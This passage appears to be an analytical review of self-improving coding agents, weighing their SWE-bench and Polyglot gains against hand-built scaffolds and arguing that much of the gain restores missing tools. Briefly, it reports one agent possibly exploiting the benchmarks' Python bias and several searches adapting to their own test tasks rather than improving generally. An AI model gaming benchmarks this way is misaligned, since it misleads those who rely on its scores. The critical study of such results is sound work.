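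Extra attempts must therefore have helped o3-mini in a way they did not help Claude. Perhaps o3-mini often stopped early or misused a tool, and a new attempt gave it another chance. Claude may have already tested and corrected its code within the first attempt, leaving mostly exercises that were too hard for it. Counting how many of o3-mini's first attempts in the benchmark logs ended without a usable solution could settle this. If the number is high, much of the gain came from fixing a problem specific to o3-mini, even though the code for the fix looks general.

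### Aider as the reference agent

Zhang and colleagues used Aider as the hand-built reference agent on Polyglot and ran it on the same 50 exercises. They report that the starting agent did worse than Aider and that the evolved agent "far surpasses" Aider. They show Aider's score only as a dotted line on a graph, so the recovered share cannot be calculated precisely. If Aider used the same model, the share must lie between 0 and 1, because Aider scored between the two agents. A difference of one exercise in Aider's score would change the share by about 0.08.

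This appears to be better evidence of progress beyond human designs than the SWE-bench run, where the evolved agent only matched OpenHands. However, Aider is a pair-programming tool, meant for a person working alongside the model. According to Steel.dev, a website that publishes benchmark rankings, Polyglot tests a model inside Aider's own editing loop, where the model sends edits in a set format. The prompt for the second attempt, which Epoch AI reprints, tells the model that the tests are correct and that it should fix the code.

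Zhang and colleagues argue that pass@1, which allows no second attempt after test feedback, is closer to realistic coding. But under pass@1, Aider lost the test feedback that its benchmark loop normally provides, while the evolved agent could still make three attempts and run its own tests between them. Some of the evolved agent's lead may therefore come from extra computation that Aider was not set up to use.

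Aider's public scores cannot fill the gap. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists 64.9% for that model, which scored 36.8% in the evolved agent. In the Aider run, the model had a second attempt and up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, so the 28-point difference does not show that Aider is the better scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues also write that Aider's developers had tested it against Polyglot for over a year. That cannot be right, because Gauthier introduced the Polyglot leaderboard in December 2024, about four months before the comparison. Aider had been developed for longer, but not with Polyglot as its target.

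A better reference would be a simple autonomous agent with o3-mini, Anthropic's editor and permission to write and run its own tests. At the prices Zhang and colleagues give, one run on all 225 exercises would cost around $19. A second run with up to three attempts per exercise would show how much of the evolved agent's lead comes from repeated attempts.

### Transfer between the two benchmarks

The improvements carried over between programming languages. Zhang and colleagues ran one search with only Python exercises and then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did somewhat worse there than the agent from the search with all languages, but much better than the starting agent or Aider. This is to be expected, since a better editor and repeated attempts hardly depend on the language.

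They also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The starting scores indicate that o3-mini solved the Polyglot exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the SWE-bench tasks:

| Agent | Polyglot | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 30.7% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 28.9% | 50.0% |

Both evolved agents can view part of a file, replace a passage and try a task up to three times. If both runs mainly restored the same missing features, each agent should do well on both benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench fits this prediction. It gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on that benchmark, although its search had used only Python projects and a different model.

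The Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, far less than the other agent's 30, so restored features alone are not enough to explain the SWE-bench result.

Its test reports may have been part of the problem. They list every test by name, which is harmless in a short exercise but could make the prompt too long in a project with thousands of tests. If some of the project's tests fail for reasons unrelated to the task, the agent will use all three attempts and submit the last, even if the first was correct.

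The editor is another possible cause, because the Polyglot agent could still overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents from the SWE-bench run, one that kept the overwriting command as the default and added options for smaller edits, and one that replaced overwriting with string replacement. The first scored 23.3% and the second 40.5%. The agents also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint, but removing the overwriting command may have mattered as much as adding a more precise way to edit. Anthropic's editor also had no command for overwriting an existing file, so removing that command would count as recovery too. An experiment that restores the editor by hand should test string replacement both with and without the overwriting command.

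## The Self-Improving Coding Agent

The Self-Improving Coding Agent also started with an editor that could only overwrite files. Robeyns and colleagues report that its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% in a run that cost about $7,000. The agent used the same October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the Darwin Gödel Machine, with o3-mini for one helper agent. But its designers had built much more around the editor, and they chose tests that measured file editing directly.

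### A crude editor in an elaborate scaffold

In the project's description, reprinted on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, the developers call the starting agent minimal and say it can "just about" modify itself. They say it lacks efficient editing tools, advanced reasoning structures, and developer tools such as tree-sitter, which parses code into a syntax tree.

| | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
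|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Overwriting it | Overwriting it |
| Running commands | Shell | Shell |
| Other tools | Calculator, opening and closing files, statistics on earlier versions | None |
| Helper agents | Coder, problem solver and reasoner | None |
| Oversight during a task | A model that checks progress every 30 seconds | None |
| Prompt for coding | A procedure with six stages | One short request |
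| Who proposes the next change | The agent | o1, with a fixed prompt |

The main agent reads the problem and passes parts of it to the helpers, which do the substantive work. Each helper returns only a result, so the main agent never sees the helpers' long conversations. The coder is prompted to explore the project, find the relevant files, make minimal edits, test the result and clean up. The overseer, a separate model call running alongside the agent, can warn an agent that is repeating steps without making progress, and can cancel it if the warning does not help.

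The starting agent was therefore bare only in its tools for editing and searching code, and people had supplied some of the parts for those too. The scaffold already showed the model its recent edits as diffs, and the agent's required libraries include diff-match-patch, which compares texts and applies patches.

### How the system picks the next parent

After each round of tests, the best version so far modifies its own code. It reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, decides on an improvement, writes it and tests it. In one log from Robeyns and colleagues, a helper compared earlier versions and looked at the best and worst results, a second helper wrote the new feature, and a third checked it independently. Because the agent chooses its own changes, better tools could also improve that choice, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine used o1 to choose the next change.

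Always building on the best version resembles the greedy variant that did about ten points worse than the full Darwin Gödel Machine, but "best" here does not mean the highest benchmark score. The system ranks versions by a utility *U* that also rewards low cost and speed:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The scaffold stops the agent after 300 seconds. It still grades whatever the agent has done by then, but halves the utility. Applied to a single task, the formula gives:

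| Outcome | Cost | Time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | $2 | 120 s | 0.85 |
| Not solved | $2 | 120 s | 0.35 |
| Not solved, after giving up early | $0.20 | 20 s | 0.48 |
| Solved, but stopped at the time limit | $4 | 300 s | 0.33 |

An agent that gives up after 20 seconds scores higher than one that has the right fix in place when time runs out. These rules also penalize overwriting long files, which is slow. If the model produces 60 tokens per second, a 10,000-token overwrite takes nearly three minutes, more than half the time allowed, while a 100-token replacement takes under two seconds.

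SWE-bench scores have little effect on this ranking. If the four benchmarks in the run have equal weight, the rise from 17% to 53% adds 0.045 to the utility. Saving either $1.80 or 54 seconds per task would add the same amount.

### Fifteen iterations

The table gives each version's results and the change the agent made to produce it. LiveCodeBench consists of short problems like those in programming competitions, and the run used 50 of them. Cost and time are averages per problem over all four benchmarks.

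| Version | Change | File editing | Symbol location | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 82% | 35% | 17% | 65% | $1.91 | 130.2 s |
| 1 | Editor that picks a method for each edit | 87% | 32% | 14% | 62% | $1.71 | 123.8 s |
| 2 | Quicker alternative to full overwrites | 92% | 31% | 17% | 58% | $2.45 | 151.4 s |
| 3 | Edits based on diffs and patterns | 82% | 33% | 22% | 64% | $1.84 | 126.9 s |
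| 4 | Simpler tests for its own diff code | 88% | 31% | 38% | 54% | $2.70 | 148.3 s |
| 5 | Code summaries based on text search | 89% | 31% | 30% | 59% | $2.17 | 134.8 s |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's inputs | 96% | 31% | 37% | 64% | $2.21 | 134.1 s |
| 7 | Verification of edits | 92% | 35% | 33% | 58% | $2.15 | 134.9 s |
| 8 | Shorter diffs in the output | 93% | 33% | 27% | 64% | $2.03 | 128.5 s |
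| 9 | Syntax-tree symbol locator | 88% | 40% | 47% | 61% | $2.03 | 126.3 s |
| 10 | Separate route for editing tasks | 87% | 41% | 46% | 66% | $1.77 | 107.0 s |
| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | 89% | 43% | 44% | 70% | $2.25 | 129.6 s |
| 12 | Locator that combines text search and syntax tree | 91% | 38% | 44% | 64% | $1.58 | 103.9 s |
| 13 | Diffs shortened according to context | 86% | 40% | 27% | 61% | $1.66 | 113.3 s |
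| 14 | Locator that parses only relevant code | 94% | 34% | 53% | 67% | $2.20 | 117.1 s |
| 15 | Not listed | 91% | 40% | 51% | 71% | $1.70 | 114.5 s |

The 36-point rise on SWE-bench is about four standard errors, and the last version scored 51%, so the improvement is not just one lucky result. The LiveCodeBench score rose by only six points, less than one standard error. Average time fell by 12%, but token use rose from 240,000 to 300,000 per problem, although several changes to the agent were meant to reduce it.

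The SWE-bench scores of 17% and 53% are also a little odd. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so one attempt per task can only produce even percentages. Averaging two attempts per task could produce these scores, but Robeyns and colleagues don't explain them.

### Matching the jumps to the changes

The largest early jump, from 22% to 38%, came with version 4, whose listed change simplified the agent's own tests. Simpler tests should not help the agent fix bugs in Django. The difference is 1.8 standard errors, so it may be partly luck. The diff-based editing from version 3 is a more likely cause than the test change, if that version's 22% was an unlucky result. Versions 4 to 8 averaged 33%, compared with 17.5% for versions 0 to 3.

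The first two editing changes did not visibly improve the SWE-bench score, even though the file-editing score rose from 82% to 92%. An agent can evidently get better at making a specified edit without fixing more bugs.

The score changes match the syntax-tree locator in version 9 more closely. The locator finds where a project defines a symbol, which is a named piece of code such as a function or class. Symbol location scores had stayed between 31% and 35% before version 9 and averaged 39% from then on. The SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% at version 9 and averaged 45% over the last seven versions.

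Consecutive rows are not always parent and child, though, which makes some steps look larger than they were. The published averages allow a rough estimate of each version's utility, assuming equal weights for the benchmarks and no timeout penalty. Version 4 scores an estimated 0.57, below the starting agent's 0.59, because it was slow and expensive. The system may therefore never have built on version 4, even though it made the biggest early jump. Version 13's estimate is also too low to make it the parent of version 14. The likely parents are versions 10 and 12, which scored 46% and 44%, so the final gain was probably not 26 points but about eight, which is within sampling error.

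None of the main features was new. By July 2024, hand-built agents had range edits, string replacement, search commands and checks on edits. AutoCodeRover, a hand-built agent from April 2024, let its model look up classes and methods through the syntax tree. Robeyns and colleagues released their code a year later, and their description of the starting agent shows they knew it lacked such tools.

The researchers acknowledge that they struggled to get the agent to propose novel, feasible and interesting ideas, and that early ideas tended to recur with variations. Poor early ideas, such as a focus on caching open files, could lower the quality of everything that followed. Results may therefore vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports only one run on these four benchmarks.

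Wang and colleagues later tested the same search method with GPT-5 models and a different starting agent, taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The score rose from 40% to 50% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a gain of about one standard error. After 360 task evaluations, the system kept producing prompts too long for the model and could make no further changes. This result gives no reason to expect gains of 36 points from the search method itself, though the test was not a replication of the original run, since both the starting agent and the models were different.

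### Tests that pointed at the gaps

Two of the four benchmarks in the original run were synthetic, and the agent had built them when prompted by the researchers. For the file-editing benchmark, it took pairs of consecutive versions from the projects used in SWE-bench. The agent then had to edit a file from the earlier version to match the later one, and its score depended on how close it came. The benchmark excluded trivial edits and complete overwrites, so every task called for a partial edit, which the starting agent had no tool for.

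In the symbol-location tasks, the agent was shown one use of a symbol in a Python project and had to return the file, line and column of the symbol's definition. Some definitions were in external libraries that were not installed. Robeyns and colleagues blame such faulty tasks for the low scores, which never exceeded 43%. They also suggest that the agent may have exploited the fact that the benchmarks were mostly in Python, since a locator that parses only Python would be less useful elsewhere.

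The agent could see from these tests which abilities mattered, though they did not reveal a solution. Of the 14 listed changes, ten concerned editing files and four concerned finding code. The agent did not add retries, a way to choose among several patches, or a test that reproduces the bug. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such synthetic tests, and four of its six changes on SWE-bench concerned neither editing nor finding code.

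The utility function probably contributed to this difference. A second attempt at a task takes more time and money, which lowers an agent's rank, and it may run into the time limit. A faster editor saves both time and money. Repeating the run without the synthetic benchmarks, and then without the rewards for low cost and speed, could separate the two influences. If the agent still built an editor and a locator in both cases, that would be stronger evidence that it identified its own weaknesses.

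### Little to gain on reasoning questions

In another run, Robeyns and colleagues used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several ways to check an answer, but they describe the benefit as marginal. (The calculator used SymPy, a mathematics library already on the starting agent's list.)

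Used alone at high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, an average of 83%. The starting agent, which could consult o3-mini, averaged 76%. In many cases the main agent handed the question to o3-mini and did not use the rest of the scaffold. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the crude reasoning steps the agent added also interrupted a model trained to reason in its own way.

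The seven-point gap is some evidence against the idea that the loop reliably finds what its scaffold lacks. Passing every question to o3-mini and returning the answer unchanged might have closed the gap, unless the agent ran o3-mini at a lower reasoning effort. That fix would have required removing code, while the changes named in the paper all add something.

A scaffold can also fail to help because the model is too weak. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its scaffold for text-based games. The model's progress rose by 15 to 39 points in four games of moderate difficulty, but not at all in NetHack, which was too hard for it. A large gain was much more likely on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model was capable of solving about half of the tasks but the starting scaffold kept it from solving most of those.

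### No hand-built agent on the same 50 tasks

Anthropic's two-tool agent and OpenHands used the same model. Putting the scores that Anthropic and Neubig and Wang reported for them into the formula for the recovered share gives:

| Reference agent | Score on all 500 tasks | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | 49% | (49 − 17)/(53 − 17) | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 53% | (53 − 17)/(53 − 17) | 1.00 |

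These are not true recovered shares, because Robeyns and colleagues ran no hand-built agent on their 50 tasks and do not say which tasks they used. The tasks are a random sample, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200, which came from three projects. But an agent that solves 49% of the full set could easily score from 36% to 62% on a sample of 50, which would put the share between about 0.5 and 1.25.

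The time limit is a bigger problem. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the initial scores lower than expected for the model. They also acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower cost, which usually affect SWE-bench scores less. Many successful runs of Anthropic's agent took hundreds of turns. Over 100 turns, a 300-second limit leaves three seconds per turn, including the time to run commands and tests.

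Part of the 36-point gain may come from fixing a handicap that hand-built agents never had, since an agent with the crude editor would probably have scored above 17% with more time. But the evolved agent reached 53% within five minutes per task, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's agent or OpenHands could have done that. The evolved agent may be a better design for quick work, even if it solves no more tasks than they do with more time.

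Running Anthropic's two-tool agent on the same 50 tasks, once with the time limit and once without, would settle most of this. Each run would cost around $100, based on the original run's average of about $2 per task.

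## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and later systems built on the same code

Most of the other groups that reused the Darwin Gödel Machine's code also kept its starting agent. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changed it only slightly, adding support for other models, a one-hour time limit and a cap on model calls. The agent remained a single loop with a shell and a file editor. They also report that the SWE-bench version came with two functions that summarize and run a project's existing tests. This supports the evidence from the diffs that the agent did not have to invent its test routines in the original run.

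### A newer model in the old scaffold

The model changed much more than the agent did. GPT-5 wrote the modifications, and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5 mini, while the original agent solved 20.0% of 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues ran three search methods from this starting agent, each with a budget of 800 task attempts. They repeated the comparison on Polyglot with two Qwen models.

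| Search method | SWE-bench Verified, from 40.0% | CPU hours | Polyglot, from 20.3% | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Stopped early | 25.4% | 572 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, ten more than the starting agent. That gain is 1.9 standard errors, without correcting for picking the best of many agents. The other two methods reached 32 and 30 tasks, so the final scores are too close to rank the three. The saving in computing time is much clearer, although part of it comes from running modifications and tests in parallel.

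The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants, which together form its family. Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 6 of 30, while agent B solved 3 of 10 and its descendants 18 of 30. A scored higher itself, but its family solved 11 of 40 tasks and B's family solved 21 of 40, so B is the more promising parent. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + *s*) and τ(1 + *f*), where *s* and *f* are the family's successes and failures, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. Draws for families with few results vary widely, so those families still have a chance of selection. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which makes the choice less random.

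Wang and colleagues checked whether this estimate predicts how good an agent's best descendant will be. When they gave more weight to agents with more test results, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's. Without the weights, the correlations were 0.51, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively, so the estimate's advantage was much smaller.

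### A shell-only start on the full benchmark

For a larger run, Wang and colleagues also removed the file editor, leaving the starting agent with only a shell, to reduce the influence of human design. They raised the time limit to five hours. The starting agent solved 53.2% of all 500 tasks with GPT-5 mini. After 8,000 task attempts, the search returned an agent that solved 61.4%.

The agent without an editor started 13 points higher than the agent with one. These scores show that GPT-5 mini could work without an editor, which left the search less to fix. The two scores come from different tasks and time limits, so the gap isn't evidence that the editor was a hindrance.

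The gain of 8.2 points is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance in individual tasks is unlikely to explain all of it. But the search used the same 500 tasks to choose the agent, which biases the final score upwards. The program's rule for adding agents allows about 220 agents in 8,000 attempts, an average of 36 attempts per agent.

One of the changes that Wang and colleagues print from their runs does very little, although they present it as an agent carrying out several self-modifications in response to one instruction. The new function sorts errors into types and composes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module", which the scaffold writes to its log. The function doesn't install anything or edit any files. The surrounding code already tested each attempt and prompted the model to revise its code if the tests failed, much as the agents in the original Darwin Gödel Machine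 runs had learned to do.

### The margin over hand-built agents

Wang and colleagues state that their 61.4% beat the best hand-built agent with GPT-5 mini on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but they do not give that agent's score. The most useful reference would be mini-SWE-agent, because it also has only a shell. If it scored *H* with GPT-5 mini, the recovered share would be (*H* − 53.2)/8.2. The table shows how much depends on *H*:

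| Hypothetical hand-built score | Recovered share | Evolved agent's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.10 | 7.4 points | 2.4 |
| 56% | 0.34 | 5.4 points | 1.7 |
| 58% | 0.59 | 3.4 points | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.4 points | 0.5 |

If the results are independent, the standard error of the evolved agent's lead over the hand-built mini-SWE-agent is about 3.1 points. The lead would reach two standard errors only if mini-SWE-agent scored about 55% or less, barely above the shell-only starting agent. If it scored higher, the lead could be due to chance.

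On SWE-bench Lite, Wang and colleagues do give a score for SWE-agent, a hand-built agent, with the same model. They tested the agent from the full run without changing it further. Of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 93 are also in SWE-bench Verified, so they report results on the other 207 separately. The task counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Agent with GPT-5 mini | All 300 tasks | The 207 unseen tasks |
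|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 132 (44.0%) | 72 (34.8%) |
| SWE-agent | 143 (47.6%) | 82 (39.6%) |
| Evolved agent | 147 (49.0%) | 83 (40.1%) |
| Recovered share | 0.73 | 0.91 |

On the unseen tasks, the evolved agent beat SWE-agent by one task, a lead of half a percentage point with a standard error of nearly five. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the design of the agent, but these results only support a tie with SWE-agent, a hand-built design from 2024. The recovered shares are also imprecise, because the gain over the starting agent is only slightly more than one standard error on either set.

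The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper's claim of "human-level" design rests on another comparison. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 57.3% of SWE-bench Lite, while the best hand-built entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 56.7%. The two agents used different models, so the scores are weak evidence of which scaffold is better.

### The successors

Several later systems keep the archive of agents and change another part of the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence that an agent sees before it modifies itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed task. This one can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at a task it failed. In the latter case, the agent adapts the other's approach to its own code instead of copying files. On Polyglot, the best agent scored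 93.2% with all these kinds of evidence, 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between agents.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) modified agents in pairs that shared their logs and code changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the changes and solved the SWE-bench tasks for the first 20 iterations, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both for the last ten. The reported rise from 20.0% to 71.0% may therefore be partly due to the better model, and the recovered share would have no clear meaning even with a good reference agent.

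In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues aimed for self-improvement on any task that a computer can evaluate. The table below covers only coding benchmarks, so it leaves out *Hyperagents*.

Two papers from late 2026 try to reduce the testing needed during the search. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) used a linear formula to predict from the text of a code change whether it was worth testing. They wrote their own starting agent, a prompt with a loop that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. They then reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule on this agent. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran no benchmark tasks during the search. Their system, ELITE, writes seven modifications of the same agent, checks that each version still runs, and has the model read the code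 and combine the changes that fit together.

| System | Starting agent | Model that solves the tasks | Tasks | Start | Finish | Hand-built agent with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine's | GPT-5 mini | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 56.7% | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same without the editor | GPT-5 mini | All 500 of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | Only on SWE-bench Lite |
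| Mendel Gödel Machine | Same as in its Huxley-Gödel Machine rerun | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | No |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Same as in its Huxley-Gödel Machine rerun | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 93.2% | No |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Tools not described | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 71.0% | No, GPT-5 instead |
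| Group-Evolving Agents | Tools not described | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 38.2% | 88.3% | No, GPT-5 instead |
| Darzi and colleagues | Prompt, tests and one retry | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 145 held-out Polyglot exercises | 57.4% | 65.2% | No |
| Darzi and colleagues | Prompt, tests and one retry | GPT-4o | 145 held-out Polyglot exercises | 22.0% | 28.4% | No |
| ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine's | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | No |
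| ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine's | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 33.3% | 45.6% | No |
| ELITE | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 71.7% | 83.3% | The starting agent itself |

The Mendel Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench is six tasks out of 60, or 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Its gain on Polyglot is far too large to be explained that way, and the best agent from that run solved 210 of the full 225 exercises.

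The starting and final Polyglot scores for Group-Evolving Agents may come from different sets of tasks. The starting score of 38.2% corresponds to a whole number of exercises out of 225 but not out of 60, while the final score of 88.3% is possible with 60 exercises but not with 225. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench may also rest on different sets of tasks. Weng and colleagues report 71.0% for Group-Evolving Agents, which is possible with 500 tasks but not with 60, and 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is possible with 60 but not with 500.

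Darzi and colleagues report the most cautious results in the table, averaged over twelve runs and measured on exercises that the search had never used. Their gains on Polyglot are only six to eight points. The search had less to add because the starting agent could already test its work and retry, abilities that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to develop during its own Polyglot run.

### Large gains from small repairs

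ELITE gives the best evidence of how quickly the inherited starting agent improves. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ren and colleagues later tested all seven modifications from the first accepted step, each a different change to the same starting agent, which had scored 60.0%. Six of the seven scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh barely worked. The combined version scored 81.7%, and four more accepted updates added only five points.

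The starting agent probably had an ordinary weakness that several of the six changes removed, or its own score was unluckily low, since six unrelated inventions are unlikely to have each added about 20 points. The printed example supports the first explanation. One modification let the agent read a command's complete output, and another gave it the exit status, the number that shows whether a command succeeded, both of which are available to any terminal user.

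Most of the gains from searches that did use benchmark scores failed to carry over to other tasks. Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from the same start, with three runs each. The searches used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and the researchers then tested the resulting agents on samples from two other benchmarks:

| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
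|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two Gödel Machines' agents gained 27 and 28 points on the 60 tasks used in the search and almost nothing on the others. If the search had mainly restored general tools, the agents should also have improved on SWE-bench Verified, which also requires fixes in large projects. Some of the gains therefore probably reflect adaptation to the 60 tasks, or to features of SWE-bench Pro, rather than restored tools or a generally better design. However, transfer evidently varies with the model and the search. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, both agents gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, and in the Mendel Gödel Machine study an agent evolved on Polyglot improved by 10 to 13 points on two other SWE-bench variants.

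The ELITE run that started from mini-SWE-agent comes closest to a test of discovery, because the starting agent was an established hand-built design. Its score rose from 43 to 50 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, a gain of about 1.5 standard errors, and by smaller amounts on the other two benchmarks. However, its starting score on SWE-bench Verified was oddly low, at 70.0% on a small sample with Claude Opus 5.5. Vals AI had measured 97.0% on the full benchmark for the older Claude Opus 5 in the same scaffold. Either the sample was unusually hard or something in the setup impaired the agent's performance. If the setup was the cause, some of the improvement may again have been repair rather than discovery.

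### Comparable with each other, but not with hand-built agents

A new search method is easier to compare with the previous one when both start from the same agent, because the starting score cancels out when their gains are compared. For this reason, the Mendel Gödel Machine's 15-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot is meaningful, even though it comes from single runs.

Because each paper starts from the same agent and uses the previous system as its baseline, it doesn't need to run a hand-built agent. This comparison doesn't establish whether either system has reached the level of OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent. Search methods could also finish close together because they all restore the same missing features, without going beyond existing designs. The three methods in the ELITE comparison searched in very different ways but finished within three points of one another on SWE-bench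 Pro.

Weng and colleagues estimate that running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $370, less than 3% of the roughly $13,000 they spent on their whole run. Cost therefore does not explain why they didn't run OpenHands with their own final model on 60 of the same tasks as a reference. They instead compared their agent's 71.0% on SWE-bench with 71.8% for OpenHands with GPT-5, and its 88.3% on Polyglot with 52.0% for Aider with GPT-5. Because both the scaffold and the model differ in each comparison, neither can separate their effects.

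For the same reason, final scores from different rows of the table should not be ranked. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 68.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks where the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7%, but nobody would conclude that the unimproved agent had the better scaffold. Liu and colleagues also ran their starting agent with other models on these tasks:

| Model | Starting agent | Mendel Gödel Machine's agent |
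|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The Qwen3-Coder-Next agent came from a separate search, while both DeepSeek models used the agent evolved with Qwen3.6. Changing only the model moved the starting score by 35 points, more than the evolved agents gained with any of these four models. Settings also matter, and Liu and colleagues let Qwen3.6 reason at length before answering but turned this off for the DeepSeek models. They also point out that their evolved agent beats GPT-5 on Polyglot with a far smaller model, but the GPT-5 score comes from the public Aider leaderboard, which also uses a different scaffold and different rules for a second attempt.

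## Shell-only starting agents with stronger models

An agent with only a shell can score well if its model is strong enough. Self-modification then has less to fix, and most gains in studies that start this way are in single digits. The largest exceptions occurred mainly because the starting agents lacked a rule about test files, rather than a tool.

### Tools written during a task

Live-SWE-agent begins every task as mini-SWE-agent, with a shell as its only tool, and writes more tools as it works. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a tool as a script the model saves to a file and runs from the shell. They kept mini-SWE-agent's loop and limits and changed only the text the model reads. The opening prompt explains how to write a tool and gives an example. After each command, the scaffold adds an instruction for the model to review its steps and decide whether a new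 tool would help. Because each task starts from the bare agent, there is no archive and no search among versions.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote about three tools per task in a test on 50 tasks. The study describes these kinds:

| Tool | Function | Closest hand-built design |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Replaces, inserts or deletes text and reports failed replacements | SWE-agent, Anthropic's editor |
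| Viewer | Shows code from a file | SWE-agent, Anthropic's editor |
| Search | Shows matches with the surrounding lines, skips irrelevant folders and stops after 20 matches | SWE-agent |
| Go analyzer | Finds definitions, references and imports in a Go file | AutoCodeRover's lookup of classes and methods |
| MARC analyzer | Prints the contents of MARC files, a format for library records | None among general-purpose agents |

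The custom editor fixes a weakness of the shell. If the model uses `sed` to replace a passage that does not occur in the file, the command changes nothing but still reports success. The editor prints a warning instead.

The prompt instructs the agent to "at least create a simple edit tool", so the agent did not have to work out that it needed an editor. When a command returns too much output, the scaffold also suggests a tool that shows fewer lines. The MARC analyzer is better evidence that the agent can recognize when it needs a tool, since the prompt doesn't mention library records. But the analyzer is a short script for one job, and an agent with a shell could write it without any special prompt.

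### Three to five points over the unchanged agent

On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain (points) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | $0.56 to $0.68 |
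| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | $0.46 to $0.48 |

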